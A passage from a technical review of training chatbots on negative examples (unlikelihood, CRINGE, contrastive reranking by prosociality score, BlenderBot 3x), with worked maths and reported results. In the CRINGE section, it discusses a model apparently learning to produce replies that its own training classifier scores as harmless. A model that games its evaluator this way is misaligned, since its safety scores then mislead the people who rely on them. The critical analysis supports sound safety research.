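$$\frac{0.3}{0.3 + 0.2} = 0.6 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{0.001}{0.001 + 0.2} \approx 0.005$$

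which is a ratio of 120. In both cases training barely changes the model when the token was already very unlikely. This is the mathematical argument for hard negatives.

The argument applies to each token separately. The push on a token depends on how likely it is after the ones before it, so even a very improbable reply can get a substantial push on every token. For example, in the insult "Only a pathetic thief would do that", the chatbot would seldom write "pathetic", but after "would do" the word "that" is almost certain. So the strongest push may fall on a harmless word in a sentence the chatbot would rarely have started.

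This favors negative examples that the model wrote itself, because it produces such sentences in actual use. *Towards Minimal Targeted Updates of Language Models with Targeted Negative Training* (Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi, 2024) tested this on toxic language. For every loss it tried, training on the model's own outputs changed the model's other behavior less, for the same drop in toxicity, than training on labeled comments written by people.

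The argument fails if text is penalized in the simplest way, by reversing the sign of the ordinary loss. The slope on the negative token is then $1-p$, which is 0.7 for the likely token ($p = 0.3$) and 0.999 for the unlikely one ($p = 0.001$). Training therefore pushes hardest on tokens the model already avoids, and it keeps pushing however unlikely they become. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes a resulting "squeezing effect", in which probability moves from all other replies to the one that was already most likely, and more of it moves when the penalized reply is less likely. If the most likely reply is "That's a good idea", penalizing a bizarre insult this way makes that approving reply more common.

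Most experiments on hard negatives use science and mathematics questions, and their results don't all agree. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* trained one copy of a model on correct answers and another on wrong ones, then chose the answer with the best ratio of the two likelihoods. Training on correct answers alone raised accuracy on a science test from 60% to 66%. Adding the second copy raised it to 81% when the wrong answers were plausible, but only to about 70% when they were text from an unrelated test. But the second copy learned to imitate wrong answers through the ordinary loss, so the slopes above don't explain the improvement.

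Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, trained a model to write convincing but wrong solutions to mathematics problems. They used these as the worse reply in a method that ranks pairs of whole replies. This gave an average improvement of 2.03% over a model already trained with reinforcement learning, whereas the model's ordinary wrong answers did not help consistently. Mu and colleagues applied unlikelihood to 50,000 wrong solutions in which their model had high confidence. Adding these to training on correct solutions lowered average accuracy from 26.2% to 25.6% for a small model and from 38.8% to 37.0% for a larger one. However, they also wanted the models to explore more varied solutions in later training.

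A negative example can also be too similar to the good reply. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) reports an attempt to strengthen refusals by training on pairs of replies. For more than 70% of the prompts, both replies were refusals, with one marked better than the other. Training moved probability away from refusals in general, and the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

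### Damage to ordinary words

A harm classifier usually labels a whole reply, so training treats every token in it as a negative example. In "That's a good idea", the problem is "good". But if the model gives "good" a probability of 0.67 and then "idea" a probability of 0.9, unlikelihood pushes "idea" down harder. CRINGE has the same weakness. If it samples an alternative to "idea" with a probability of 0.05, the slope on "idea" is 0.95. *Negative Self-Distillation* (2026) makes this objection to unlikelihood in mathematical reasoning, where the penalty falls heavily on punctuation and spaces because the model predicts them with near certainty.

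Training on good replies at the same time repairs much of this damage, because good replies contain the same ordinary words. Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi found that without such positive examples, their model wrote only garbled text after a few training steps.

They also avoided penalizing ordinary words by using a classifier that marks the toxic words within a reply. Their model had 220 million parameters and had learned to reply to online comments. They generated replies, marked the toxic words as negatives, and used the ordinary loss on the rest. They compared the reversed ordinary loss and unlikelihood with their own method, which sets a target for every token. If a token is bad, the target sets its probability to zero and rescales the probabilities of the other tokens. For the shopper, removing "good" would leave "bad" with 0.73 and "strange" with 0.27. Where no token is bad, the target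 is the original model's prediction. They tested several versions of this method, and the table shows the one that reduced toxicity the most.

| Training method | Replies with toxic words | Stray "??" tokens | Repeated words | Replies identical to the original model's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.2% | 4 | 16 | 100% |
| Reversed ordinary loss | 1.8% | 136 | 287 | 2% |
| Unlikelihood | 1.7% | 1,122 | 23 | 20% |
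| Fixed target | 1.0% | 3 | 21 | 40% |

Unlikelihood training removed most of the toxic words but put stray question marks into about one reply in twenty. The likely cause is that all tokens share the network's weights, so a change meant for one logit moves others too. The loss's gradients don't directly predict the question marks, because a token with almost no probability gets almost no upward push. The fixed target prevents these unintended changes by holding every token near its original probability, but it requires a second copy of the model during training and a label for each word.

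The same classifier marked the training data and produced the toxicity figures, and it is not very accurate, with an F1 of about 66. Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi warn that their method can make similar bad words more common if the classifier missed them in training. When training makes one insult less likely, some of its probability may go to another that the classifier didn't flag.

### The CRINGE loop

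A single round of training uses whatever labeled replies are available. For safety, these are mostly not chatbot replies at all. Arora and colleagues assembled the safety data that Adolphs and colleagues also used, and most of it consists of single comments by people. Arora and colleagues had to use each comment twice, once as the user's message and once as the reply. Negatives like these are off-policy. Adolphs and colleagues then add on-policy ones by repeating four steps:

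1. Train the model on the good and harmful replies, with the ordinary loss for the good ones and CRINGE for the harmful ones.
2. Have the trained model write new replies to the messages in the original training data.
3. Label each new reply as good or harmful with a classifier trained on the original labels.
4. Add the new replies to the training data and return to the first step.

People could do the labeling in the third step, but a classifier is much cheaper. Its role is similar to that of a reward model, which scores a model's outputs during reinforcement learning.

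The loop produces hard negatives automatically. Adolphs and colleagues generated replies with beam search, so the tokens in a harmful reply tend to have high probabilities, where the loss is steep. The loop can also correct the model if the first round replaced one insult with another, because the new insult will appear in the second round's replies and the classifier may mark it as harmful.

### The toxic-prompt test

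Adolphs and colleagues reused the test from Arora and colleagues, in which a 400-million-parameter BlenderBot replies to abusive Wikipedia comments. They ran the loop for two rounds with $k = 5$. The first results column shows the share of replies the safety classifier judged safe. The second comes from Perspective API, which was not used in training. The last shows word overlap with human replies in friendly conversation.

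| Method | Safe, training classifier | Safe, Perspective API | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 59.4% | 77.2% | 15.9 |
| Reranking | 74.6% | – | 15.3 |
| Unlikelihood | 86.7% | 93.8% | 16.5 |
| DIRECTOR | 95.2% | 100.0% | 16.4 |
| CRINGE, one round | 94.5% | 97.5% | 16.5 |
| CRINGE, two rounds | 99.9% | 99.9% | 16.6 |

Adolphs and colleagues copied the reranking result from the earlier paper and ran the other methods themselves, so their figures for the baseline and DIRECTOR differ slightly from those Arora and colleagues reported.

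Both penalties left far fewer unsafe replies than reranking did, and neither needs a classifier after training. One round of CRINGE left 5.5% of replies unsafe, compared with 13.3% for unlikelihood. Adolphs and colleagues tried several weights and learning rates for each method, so poor settings probably don't explain the gap. Word overlap rose slightly, so the gain in safety did not make ordinary conversation worse, at least by this rough measure.

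The 99.9% is less impressive than it looks because the same classifier labeled replies in the loop and scored them in the test. If it labels a certain kind of sarcastic insult as harmless, those insults enter the second round as good examples, training makes them more common, and the test counts them as safe. The score therefore shows that the model learned to produce replies that this classifier almost always labels as harmless.

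Perspective provides the more independent evidence. The model's score on it rose from 77.2% to 97.5% after one round of CRINGE and to 99.9% after two, so the gain did not come merely from exploiting the quirks of one classifier. However, Perspective rated the baseline as much less toxic than the other classifier did, which left less room to tell the methods apart. DIRECTOR scored 100.0% on the same test, so these results do not support the claim that two rounds of CRINGE are safer than DIRECTOR.

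Neither column is much evidence of whether the replies were appropriate. When a user wrote that he hated some people and hoped they would die, the baseline said it wanted to see them "go out with a bang". The CRINGE model said it was sorry to hear that and asked about hobbies. It answered an obscene message by saying it was sorry the user felt that way, then mentioned its cat. Neither CRINGE reply is abusive, but the first offers sympathy to someone who has just wished others dead. Adolphs and colleagues did not ask people to rate the safety of the replies. When Arora and colleagues did so for DIRECTOR, people accepted far fewer replies than the classifier did.

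### Where the second round's gain comes from

The second round adds on-policy negatives, but it also adds the replies that the classifier approved, as positive examples, and trains the model for longer. Any of these changes could have contributed to the rise from 94.5% to 99.9%. The approved replies probably far outnumber the negatives. After one round, 94.5% of replies to the test prompts passed the classifier. If the rate was similar for the training messages, the loop added about 17 positives for every negative.

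We can't tell from the counts alone whether the positive or negative examples mattered more, because the model also learns little from each of its own good replies. The ordinary loss has a slope of $p-1$ on the token it reinforces, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that token. If $p$ is already 0.9, a positive example pushes the token up with a strength of only 0.1, while unlikelihood would push the same token down with a strength of 0.9 in a negative example. Seventeen positives would then have a combined strength of 1.7, against 0.9 for the one negative. CRINGE's push on the negative would be at least as strong as unlikelihood's, and $\alpha$ multiplies it further. Either kind of example could plausibly account for much of the improvement.

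Some recent safety methods train only on replies that classifiers judge safe. *ThinkSafe* (2026) has a reasoning model write its own replies to harmful and harmless prompts, keeps those that a safety classifier accepts, and fine-tunes the model on them. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) samples 64 replies to each adversarial prompt, judges each reply by a majority vote of three classifiers, and trains on a randomly chosen reply that passed. Both methods use harmful replies only to identify what to leave out or which prompts are difficult.

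The benefit of a second round of training also varies by task. When Adolphs and colleagues trained BlenderBot to avoid contradicting itself, the share of replies that a classifier judged consistent rose from 95.3% after one round to 96.5% after two. In open conversation, where the labels were people's approval or disapproval, average word overlap with good human replies was 17.8 after both rounds. On topics absent from the training data, the overlap fell from 18.4 to 17.8, possibly because the model had overfitted.

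A later experiment at Meta rules out one possible explanation for the second round's gain, that it simply continued the first round's training. In *Some things are more CRINGE than others*, Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model to follow instructions, starting both rounds from the same fine-tuned model. The share of replies that a language model judged better than a reference model's still rose, from 45.9% after the first round to 47.7% after the second. But the second round again added both good and bad replies, and the test measured general helpfulness. To isolate the effect of harmful replies, researchers would have to run the second round once with only the new good replies and once with only the new bad ones, for the same number of training steps.

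## What changes when a prosociality score reorders the negatives?

In the CRINGE loop, a classifier labels each reply as good or harmful. Das and Srihari instead use a prosociality score to help rank several replies to the same message, and they train the model to prefer each reply to those ranked below it. The evasive reply to the shopper can then be a negative example when paired with the honest reply and a good example when paired with the approving one.

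Chatbots trained on deliberately provocative conversations still miss subtle problems that come up naturally, and they sometimes reply inappropriately in harmless conversations. Das and Srihari were concerned about these faults, so they audited general-purpose language models on both casual and provocative conversations to see how readily the models produced unsafe replies.

A classifier can label far more replies than people can, but its labels are only useful if they resemble people's. Das and Srihari report a kappa of between 0.48 and 0.67 for the agreement between classifier and annotators. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

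$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases in which the two agree, and $p_e$ is the share in which they would agree by chance. Suppose the only labels are "casual" and "not casual", and both the classifier and a person call 80% of replies casual. They would agree on 68% of replies by chance. A kappa of 0.48 then means that they agree on 83%, and a kappa of 0.67 means 89%. That is good enough for a rough comparison of models, but in this example the classifier and the person would still disagree on between one reply in nine and one in six.

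### How CoNT ranks whole replies

The training method comes from *CONT* (An, Feng and colleagues, 2022), which tested it on translation, summarization and similar tasks. CoNT starts by training a model with the ordinary loss until that stops helping. The model then writes several candidates for each input using diverse beam search, and a program ranks them by BLEU, a measure of word overlap with a reference text written by a person:

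$$\text{BLEU} = b \times (p_1 \, p_2 \, p_3 \, p_4)^{1/4}$$

The term $p_n$ is the share of the candidate's $n$-word sequences that also occur in the reference, and $b$ lowers the score for candidates shorter than the reference. An exact copy of the reference scores 1.

CoNT forms every possible pair from the ranked texts, so 16 texts give 120 pairs. In each pair, $y^+$ is the text with the better rank and $y^-$ is the one with the worse rank. The pairwise margin loss is

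$$\mathcal{L}(y^+, y^-) = \max\left(0,\; \cos(z_x, z_{y^-}) - \cos(z_x, z_{y^+}) + \xi\right)$$

$$\xi = \gamma\left(\text{rank}(y^-) - \text{rank}(y^+)\right)$$

The vector $z_x$ is an average of the numbers the model computes while processing the input, and $z_y$ is the same kind of average for a candidate. Their cosine, which ranges from −1 to 1, measures how closely the two vectors align. The loss is zero once the better candidate's cosine with the input exceeds the worse one's by at least the margin $\xi$. An and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.01, so the margin is 0.01 between neighbours in the ranking and 0.09 between the first and tenth candidates.

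Das and Srihari build on this loss, but the indices in their version leave it unclear which reply in a pair is better. The signs above come from CoNT.

The loss pushes the two similarities in a pair apart until they differ by the pair's margin, so the model learns only from pairs that it still orders wrongly or orders correctly by less than the margin. The push is equally strong however probable the replies are, whereas unlikelihood and CRINGE hardly push on a token that the model would almost never generate.

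Earlier contrastive methods used the InfoNCE loss, which has one positive and treats all negatives alike, so it penalizes a near-perfect translation among the negatives as much as an unrelated sentence. An and colleagues varied both the loss and the supply of negatives on Romanian-to-English translation. The table gives BLEU scores on a scale from 0 to 100. The same model scored 28.21 with the ordinary loss alone.

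| Source of negatives | All negatives treated alike | Candidates ranked in pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Other texts in the batch | 27.79 | 29.86 |
| Other texts in the batch and the model's own candidates | 29.64 | 30.91 |

Ranking the candidates and adding the model's own outputs helped about equally. Using neither made the model slightly worse than ordinary training did.

The margin loss changes the similarities directly. It affects the probability of a bad reply only indirectly, because the similarities and the token probabilities depend on the same network weights. An and colleagues therefore also use the similarities to choose among finished candidates. On Romanian, contrastive training alone raised BLEU from 28.21 to 30.54, and using the similarities during decoding added only 0.37. On German-to-English translation, training added 0.51 and decoding another 0.86. So ordinary decoding, which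 doesn't use the similarities, may miss some of what a model trained this way has learned.

Training takes two to four times as long as with the ordinary loss, mainly because the model has to generate new candidate replies throughout.

### Where the negatives come from

Unlike a translation model, which makes plenty of mistakes on its own, a chatbot may produce few unsafe replies. Das and Srihari therefore combine the chatbot's own candidates with replies from an unsafe generator and other replies in the batch, the group of conversations the program processes together.

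Replies from the batch were written to answer other messages. Condolences for a dead dog make no sense as an answer to the shopper, but they aren't unsafe. Such replies can teach the model to stay on the subject, although it probably knows how to do that already. An and colleagues plotted the vectors from their translation experiment and found that ordinary training had already moved unrelated sentences away from the correct translation.

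The model's own candidates are much closer to what a user would see. They expose the model to its actual mistakes and change as it improves. But the score only ranks them, so even when every candidate is harmless, the model learns to avoid the one ranked lowest.

The unsafe generator supplies replies that are actually bad. Das and Srihari trained it on data from *The Moral Integrity Corpus* (Ziems, Yu and colleagues, 2022), a collection of about 38,000 questions and chatbot replies. The questions come from the Reddit forum AskReddit, and the replies from three chatbots of the time, including BlenderBot. The corpus is a better source than lists of abusive comments because its replies are fluent answers to questions, and their faults are often moral ones that a list of banned words would miss.

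For each exchange, three annotators each wrote a rule of thumb that applied to the reply. They noted whether the reply agreed with the rule and rated how serious it would be to violate the rule, from 1 for "fine" to 5 for "worst". The severity rating therefore applies to the rule, not the reply, and the same reply can violate one rule while following another. In one example, a chatbot says it smokes marijuana to relax and that this helps its anxiety. The reply violates a rule against breaking the law but agrees with a rule that people should be able to use any medical treatment that works.

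Das and Srihari describe selecting examples with a severity greater than five, but the scale of Ziems and colleagues doesn't go above five. They may have meant five or some other cutoff. The cutoff matters for repeating the experiment, because a generator trained only on the worst violations would write cruder replies than one trained on everything from "bad" upward.

### Multiplying word overlap by prosociality

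BLEU can't tell a decent reply from an indecent one, so Das and Srihari rank the candidates by a product:

$$\text{rank score}(y) = \text{BLEU}(y, y_{\text{ref}}) \times P(\text{social})$$

Suppose the reference reply to the shopper is "I don't think that an honest person would do that." The insulting candidate, "Only a pathetic thief would do that", shares its last three words with the reference. The honest candidate makes the same point as the reference but shares almost no words with it. The table uses the prosociality scores from the first example and BLEU values invented to fit these overlaps.

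| Candidate | BLEU | Prosociality score | Product | Rank by BLEU | Rank by product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulting | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.0600 | 1 | 1 |
| Honest | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.0475 | 3 | 2 |
| Evasive | 0.04 | 0.45 | 0.0180 | 4 | 3 |
| Approving | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.0048 | 2 | 4 |

The approving reply falls from second place to last, which reverses two of the six pairs. In one of those pairs, the honest reply was the negative under BLEU alone, but the approving reply is the negative under the product.

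The margin loss shows what this does to training. Suppose the conversation has a similarity of 0.62 to the approving reply and 0.55 to the honest one. In the BLEU ranking, the approving reply is one place higher and already more similar by 0.07, so the loss is zero and the model keeps its preference. In the new ranking, the honest reply is two places higher, and the loss is

$$0.62 - 0.55 + 0.02 = 0.09$$

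Training now raises the similarity of the honest reply and lowers that of the approving one.

But the insulting reply still ranks above the honest one, because 0.060 is greater than 0.0475. If the insult's similarity to the conversation is 0.40, this pair has a loss of 0.55 − 0.40 + 0.01, or 0.16, and training pushes the insult up and the honest reply down. This cancels the upward push that the honest reply gets from its pair with the approving reply. Das and Srihari acknowledge that a less social reply can rank higher if it shares enough words with the reference.

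A candidate $a$ beats a candidate $b$ whenever its advantage in BLEU is larger than its disadvantage in prosociality, with both measured as ratios:

$$\frac{\text{BLEU}_a}{\text{BLEU}_b} > \frac{P_b(\text{social})}{P_a(\text{social})}$$

Here the insult has four times the BLEU of the honest reply, while the honest reply has only 3.2 times the prosociality score.

A good reply in conversation can take many forms, so one candidate's BLEU can easily be several times another's by chance. Prost, the chatbot that Kim and colleagues trained on ProsocialDialog, scored only about 0.04 out of 1 on BLEU against the crowdworkers' replies in that dataset. When scores are this low, a single shared phrase can multiply a candidate's BLEU. If a candidate shares no four-word sequence with the reference, the formula gives it a BLEU of zero, so the product is zero whatever its prosociality score. Smoothing the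 counts can avoid this, but the ranking then depends partly on the smoothing method.

Raising the prosociality score to a power would give it more influence. If the scores are squared, the insult gets 0.018 and the honest reply 0.045, and any exponent above about 1.2 puts the honest reply first. However, the classifier's mistakes would also have more influence.

### Putting safety before quality

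Other methods don't allow such trades between safety and quality. SafeDPO works with pairs of replies in which one is marked as preferred. *BSO* (2026) explains that SafeDPO swaps the two if the preferred reply is unsafe and the other is safe. According to *Suan* (2026), SafeDPO discards the pair if both replies are unsafe. If the honest reply counts as safe and the insult as unsafe, SafeDPO therefore always prefers the honest reply, regardless of word overlap.

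*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) separates safe candidate replies from harmful ones before using the product of two scores. One model gives each reply a helpfulness score $r$, and another gives it a harm score $c$, which is negative when the reply is safe. The preferred reply is the safe one with the lowest value of $r \times c$. For example, a helpful reply with $r = 2$ and $c = -3$ gets −6. A curt refusal with $r = -1$ and $c = -4$ gets +4 and loses, although it is slightly safer. Without the separation, an unhelpful and harmful reply with $r = -2$ and $c = 3$ would also get −6 and tie for first place. If no candidate is safe, the method skips the prompt.

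*ProSocialAlign* (2025) applies the same order of priorities as the model generates text. It removes continuations that would enable harm and then optimizes prosocial qualities among those that remain.

A strict cutoff makes better use of an accurate classifier, but it magnifies small errors near the cutoff. If a decent reply's score slips from 0.52 to 0.48, the product falls by 8%, whereas a cutoff at 0.5 moves the reply from the safe group to the unsafe one. The binary classifier that Das and Srihari use for reranking is 79.2% accurate. Suppose it is equally accurate on social and unsocial replies and its errors are independent. Given one reply of each kind, it would label both correctly 63% of the time, give them the same label 33% of the time, and reverse them 4% of the time. A cutoff would then put relatively few pairs in the wrong order, but it would treat the two replies as equally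 safe in a third of pairs. The product would still use the difference between the two scores in those cases, although the unsocial reply might have the higher score.

### Using the score to choose the reply

CoNT chooses the final output with a weighted sum of similarity and probability:

$$y^* = \arg\max_{y}\left\{\alpha \cos(z_x, z_y) + (1-\alpha)\prod_t p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right\}$$

Das and Srihari keep a weighted form of this kind, set the weight to 0.4, and include each candidate's prosociality score. They can't use BLEU during decoding because a new message has no reference reply. The prosociality score helps decide which replies count as negatives during training and which reply the user sees during decoding.

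How much each term matters depends on its size as well as its weight. A ten-token reply, for example, may have a probability of only 0.001. With $\alpha$ at 0.4, the probability term in CoNT's formula as written would contribute 0.0006, while a similarity of 0.55 would contribute 0.22, so the choice would depend almost entirely on similarity. In practice, An and colleagues adjust the probability for length. A common adjustment takes the geometric average over the tokens, which would raise this reply's value to 0.5 and make the two terms similar in size. In their German-to-English experiment, values of $\alpha$ between 0.3 and 0.7 worked well.

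### A reranker that doesn't read the conversation

In the table above, the approving reply has a prosociality score of 0.08, which makes sense only if you know what the shopper is planning. Das and Srihari's reranker takes the reference reply and the candidate as input in training, and only the candidate in decoding, without the conversation in either case.

The reference reply can supply some of the missing context. If a crowdworker wrote that an honest person wouldn't do that, a classifier may detect that "That's a good idea" takes the opposite position. But the classifier has no reference once the chatbot is in use. "That's a good idea. Enjoy the extra cash!" could then plausibly score 0.90, against 0.95 for the honest reply, and a difference of 0.05 would rarely outweigh the model's own ranking. Insults and threats are easier to detect without context, so reranking during decoding should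 work better on them than on cheerful agreement with something wrong, which is the kind of subtle failure the method is meant to address.

The score can also count against a reply that openly disapproves. Kim and colleagues tested two versions of Prost on toxic Reddit comments. The version that wrote a rule of thumb before replying disagreed with the comments in 38.7% of its replies, compared with 14.8% for the version that replied directly. But an automatic classifier marked 19.3% of the first version's replies as offensive, compared with 6.0% of the second's. Kim and colleagues think the likely reason is that classifiers mislabel disagreement as offensive, since they handle negation poorly and react to particular words. A reranker with this weakness would rank a vague reply above a clear objection such as "It's wrong to call people animals."

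A reranker can evaluate each reply together with the request. *Advancing LLM Safe Alignment with Safety Representation Ranking* (2025) describes a small ranking model that scores how well the two match, using the chatbot's internal representations of both. Each training list contains at least one safe and one unsafe reply to the same request, so the model has to learn what distinguishes them.

### Removing one part at a time

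Das and Srihari tested their method on EmpatheticDialogues, a collection of about 25,000 short conversations. Unlike ProsocialDialog, it wasn't designed around bad behaviour, so it is a fair test of whether a chatbot behaves well when unprovoked. They removed one part of the method at a time and used a classifier to give each reply one of the five ProsocialDialog labels. This classifier is separate from the reranker, and its test accuracy is 76.7%, close to the 77.1% of Kim and colleagues' best classifier.

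The table's caution column combines the three grades of caution, and the last column also includes "needs intervention". The remaining replies were labelled casual.

| Version | Needs intervention | Some degree of caution | All four flagged labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.9% | 12.8% | 13.7% |
| No reranking in decoding | 1.8% | 12.2% | 14.0% |
| No reranking in training | 1.6% | 13.6% | 15.2% |
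| No unsafe samples | 4.9% | 17.6% | 22.5% |

Reranking in either decoding or training cuts the rate of "needs intervention" replies by about half, but its effect on the total share of flagged replies is much less impressive. Reranking in decoding lowers the total by only 0.3 percentage points, because "needs intervention" falls by 0.9 points while caution rises by 0.6. Reranking in training lowers the total by 1.5 points, split about evenly between intervention and caution.

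The unsafe samples lower the total by 8.8 points, nearly six times as much as reranking in training. Having bad replies in the pool therefore mattered far more than using the prosociality score to help order them. Without the unsafe generator, the model learns only from its own candidates and unrelated replies, and these may include little that is unsafe.

This result is surprising given the argument for on-policy negatives, because replies from a separate generator are off-policy. The margin loss may partly explain it. Its push doesn't shrink when the model gives a reply a low probability, so an off-policy reply can still have a large effect if its similarity to the conversation is high. That is probably true of a fluent answer to the same message but not of an unrelated reply from the batch. Das and Srihari's experiment doesn't test this explanation. A test would need to compare the same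 unsafe replies under the margin loss and under a loss such as CRINGE.

We also can't easily tell how much safer a reply becomes when its label changes from intervention to caution. Kim and colleagues designed the labels for the problematic speaker's messages, so a chatbot that tells a frightened user to call an ambulance might get the label "needs intervention" because its reply is about an emergency. If reranking replaced that reply with vague sympathy, the rate of "needs intervention" would fall even though the conversation got worse, so this rate doesn't measure how often replies are dangerous. A classifier related to the one that assigns these labels also helped to shape the replies.

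Das and Srihari report no variances for these results. We can at least estimate how many replies each version would need for a difference to exceed two standard errors, if the replies were independent:

| Comparison with the full method | Difference | Replies needed per version |
|---|---|---|
| All flagged labels, no unsafe samples | 8.8 points | about 150 |
| Needs intervention, no reranking in decoding | 0.9 points | about 1,300 |
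| All flagged labels, no reranking in training | 1.5 points | about 4,400 |
| All flagged labels, no reranking in decoding | 0.3 points | about 106,000 |

A small test would be enough to detect the effect of the unsafe samples. The 0.3-point effect of reranking during decoding would be too small to distinguish from noise in almost any test researchers are likely to run, although comparing replies to the same messages could somewhat reduce the sample size needed.

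These estimates include only the uncertainty from the choice of test messages. Retraining the same model with a different random seed can also change the result. In their safety fine-tuning experiments, Zhang and colleagues reported spreads of about 0.3 to 4 percentage points around the harmful rates. Their models' harmful rates were mostly much higher, so the spread on EmpatheticDialogues could be smaller. Still, a difference of 1.5 points between single training runs is weak evidence that reranking in training reduces the total.

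### Human comparisons with other chatbots

People also compared the finished chatbot with Prost, GPT-4 and COSMO. Das and Srihari used Kim and colleagues' format, in which judges see two replies to the same conversation and choose the better one for prosociality, engagement, respect, coherence and overall quality, with ties allowed. This avoids relying on a classifier, but none of the three comparisons isolates the effect of reranking.

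Prost learned from human replies with the ordinary loss and never trained on negatives. It also has a different base model from Das and Srihari's chatbot, so a difference between the two could come from the base model, the unsafe samples, the margin loss or the reranking. COSMO is a closer match, because their chatbot is a retrained COSMO-3B. But the original COSMO lacks all of their changes, including the additional training on prosocial conversations. GPT-4 differs in almost every respect, including its size and the kind of answers its developers trained it to give.

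Training data alone can produce a large difference in such tests. Kim and colleagues had people compare Prost with GPT-3 on ProsocialDialog, and the judges preferred Prost overall in 75.2% of cases and GPT-3 in 10.7%. Against a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, the figures were 59.1% and 20.2%. No classifier reranked Prost's replies. Kim and colleagues point out that Prost, unlike the two GPT-3 models, had learned from the same kind of conversation that appeared in the test.

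Measuring what the prosociality score contributes would require comparing the full method with the versions without reranking, using the same base model, the same unsafe samples and several training runs of each. The judges would also need to see the whole conversation, since the reranker doesn't. Even a clear result would apply mainly to small models. COSMO-3B has three billion parameters and readily approved of the shopper's plan, so it had obvious faults that training on the unsafe samples could correct.

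## Do classifier-chosen negatives make large assistants safer?

The safety tests of CRINGE used abusive comments from Wikipedia and a chatbot with 400 million parameters. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) used CRINGE to train BlenderBot 3, a Meta chatbot with 175 billion parameters, on its conversations with the public. They named the result BlenderBot 3x.

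### Labelling a public deployment

BlenderBot 3 opened to adults in the United States in August 2022. By mid-November it had written 2.76 million replies in the 228,000 or so conversations that users agreed to share. A safety classifier replaced any reply it flagged with a stock one, so the unsafe replies that reached users were the ones it had missed. Xu and colleagues called a conversation adversarial if the classifier had flagged more than 5% of its messages, and about a quarter of conversations met that definition. Crowdworkers judged a sample and found 0.6% of the bot's replies inappropriate in standard conversations and 2.4% in adversarial ones. Users' messages were inappropriate far more often, at 4.8% and 23%. The bot's rates are low, but they imply about 30,000 inappropriate replies over the whole period.

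Users could mark replies with a thumbs up or a thumbs down, but they marked fewer than one in twenty, and their marks were unreliable. Crowdworkers rated as good 46% of the replies that users had reported as inappropriate. Xu and colleagues therefore trained a reward model, here a classifier that predicts whether people would call a reply good or bad. They trained it on 94,428 user reactions, 22,928 crowdworker judgments and several existing safety datasets. "Bad" covered nonsense and changes of topic as well as abuse. The reward model correctly classified 87.5% of the replies on which all three crowdworkers agreed.

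They also retrained the safety classifier on the deployment data, which raised its F1 for unsafe messages in that data from 51 to 98. The old classifier had little chance of scoring well, because the bot's unsafe replies in that data were ones the classifier had already missed.

For the first CRINGE round, both classifiers labelled the deployment replies as good or bad. Xu and colleagues dropped replies labelled good from the conversations of users who had written something unsafe. Later rounds followed the usual CRINGE loop and added the newly trained model's own replies.

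From the second round on, a reply counted as good or bad only if the probability of that label was above 80%. Wrong labels do harm because training makes the model imitate bad replies labeled "good" and avoid good replies labeled "bad". The cutoff removes doubtful cases, but it also discards some data and keeps any wrong label that the classifier scores above 80%. Xu and colleagues also added simple rules for repeated phrases and missing punctuation, which the reward model had failed to detect.

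Crowdworkers compared the versions on replies to 213 held-out conversations:

| Version | Good | Inappropriate | Nonsensical |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot 3 | 85.3% | 1.3% | 4.6% |
| One CRINGE round | 88.7% | 1.3% | 6.0% |
| Two rounds | 90.9% | 0.6% | 5.1% |
| Three rounds (BlenderBot 3x) | 94.4% | 0.4% | 2.5% |

Most of the improvement is in general quality. Crowdworkers judged 13 per thousand of the old bot's replies inappropriate, and 4 per thousand of the new one's. They would have had to judge about 830 independent replies from each version for that difference to exceed two standard errors, and Xu and colleagues don't state how many they judged. Members of the public who talked to both versions flagged 0.15% of the old bot's replies and 0.07% of the new one's as inappropriate, which agrees with the crowdworkers' result but is probably based on only a few flags.

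A more serious limit is that all 213 conversations were ones the researchers deemed safe. The old bot's worst rate, 2.4%, came from adversarial conversations, and BlenderBot 3x has no matching figure from human evaluation.

### Negatives or just better data?

BlenderBot 3x's training combined new conversations, a filter that picked out the good replies, and negative examples. Xu and colleagues tested the effect of each separately on a 3-billion-parameter version. They scored its replies with the reward model and by word overlap with reference replies written by experts.

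| Added to the training data | Good replies, by reward model | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83.3% | 16.52 |
| All the bot's deployment replies | 84.2% | 16.63 |
| Only the replies labelled good | 90.3% | 16.64 |
| Good replies, plus bad ones as negatives | 90.4% | 17.48 |
| The same, after a second round | 94.5% | 17.76 |

The new conversations alone did very little. Keeping only the good replies added 6.1 percentage points, and the negatives added 0.1. The negatives had a larger effect on word overlap, so they probably had some use, but this is weak evidence that the bad replies drove the improvement. The second round added good and bad replies together, as in the original CRINGE experiments. Nobody trained the 175-billion-parameter model on good replies only, so we don't know how much of its rise to 94.4% came from the negatives.

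Safety in the small model depended on a different factor. Xu and colleagues sorted deployment conversations into four levels, from entirely safe to heavily adversarial, and had the retrained safety classifier judge the replies. The table shows only the safest and most adversarial levels. From the third row on, each version adds something to the one in the second row.

| Version | Safe replies, safe conversations | Safe replies, most adversarial | Good replies, by reward model |
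|---|---|---|---|
| Original small model | 98.2% | 64.2% | 83.3% |
| CRINGE with the reward model's labels | 97.8% | 59.8% | 90.4% |
| Plus unsafe replies as negatives | 98.0% | 64.8% | 71.3% |
| Plus one stock reply for unsafe moments | 100% | 99.4% | 39.7% |
| Plus varied stock replies | 100% | 99.4% | 87.7% |
| Plus varied stock replies, also used as negatives in safe conversations | 100% | 99.6% | 90.4% |
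| Plus all of these except the single stock reply | 100% | 99.8% | 88.8% |

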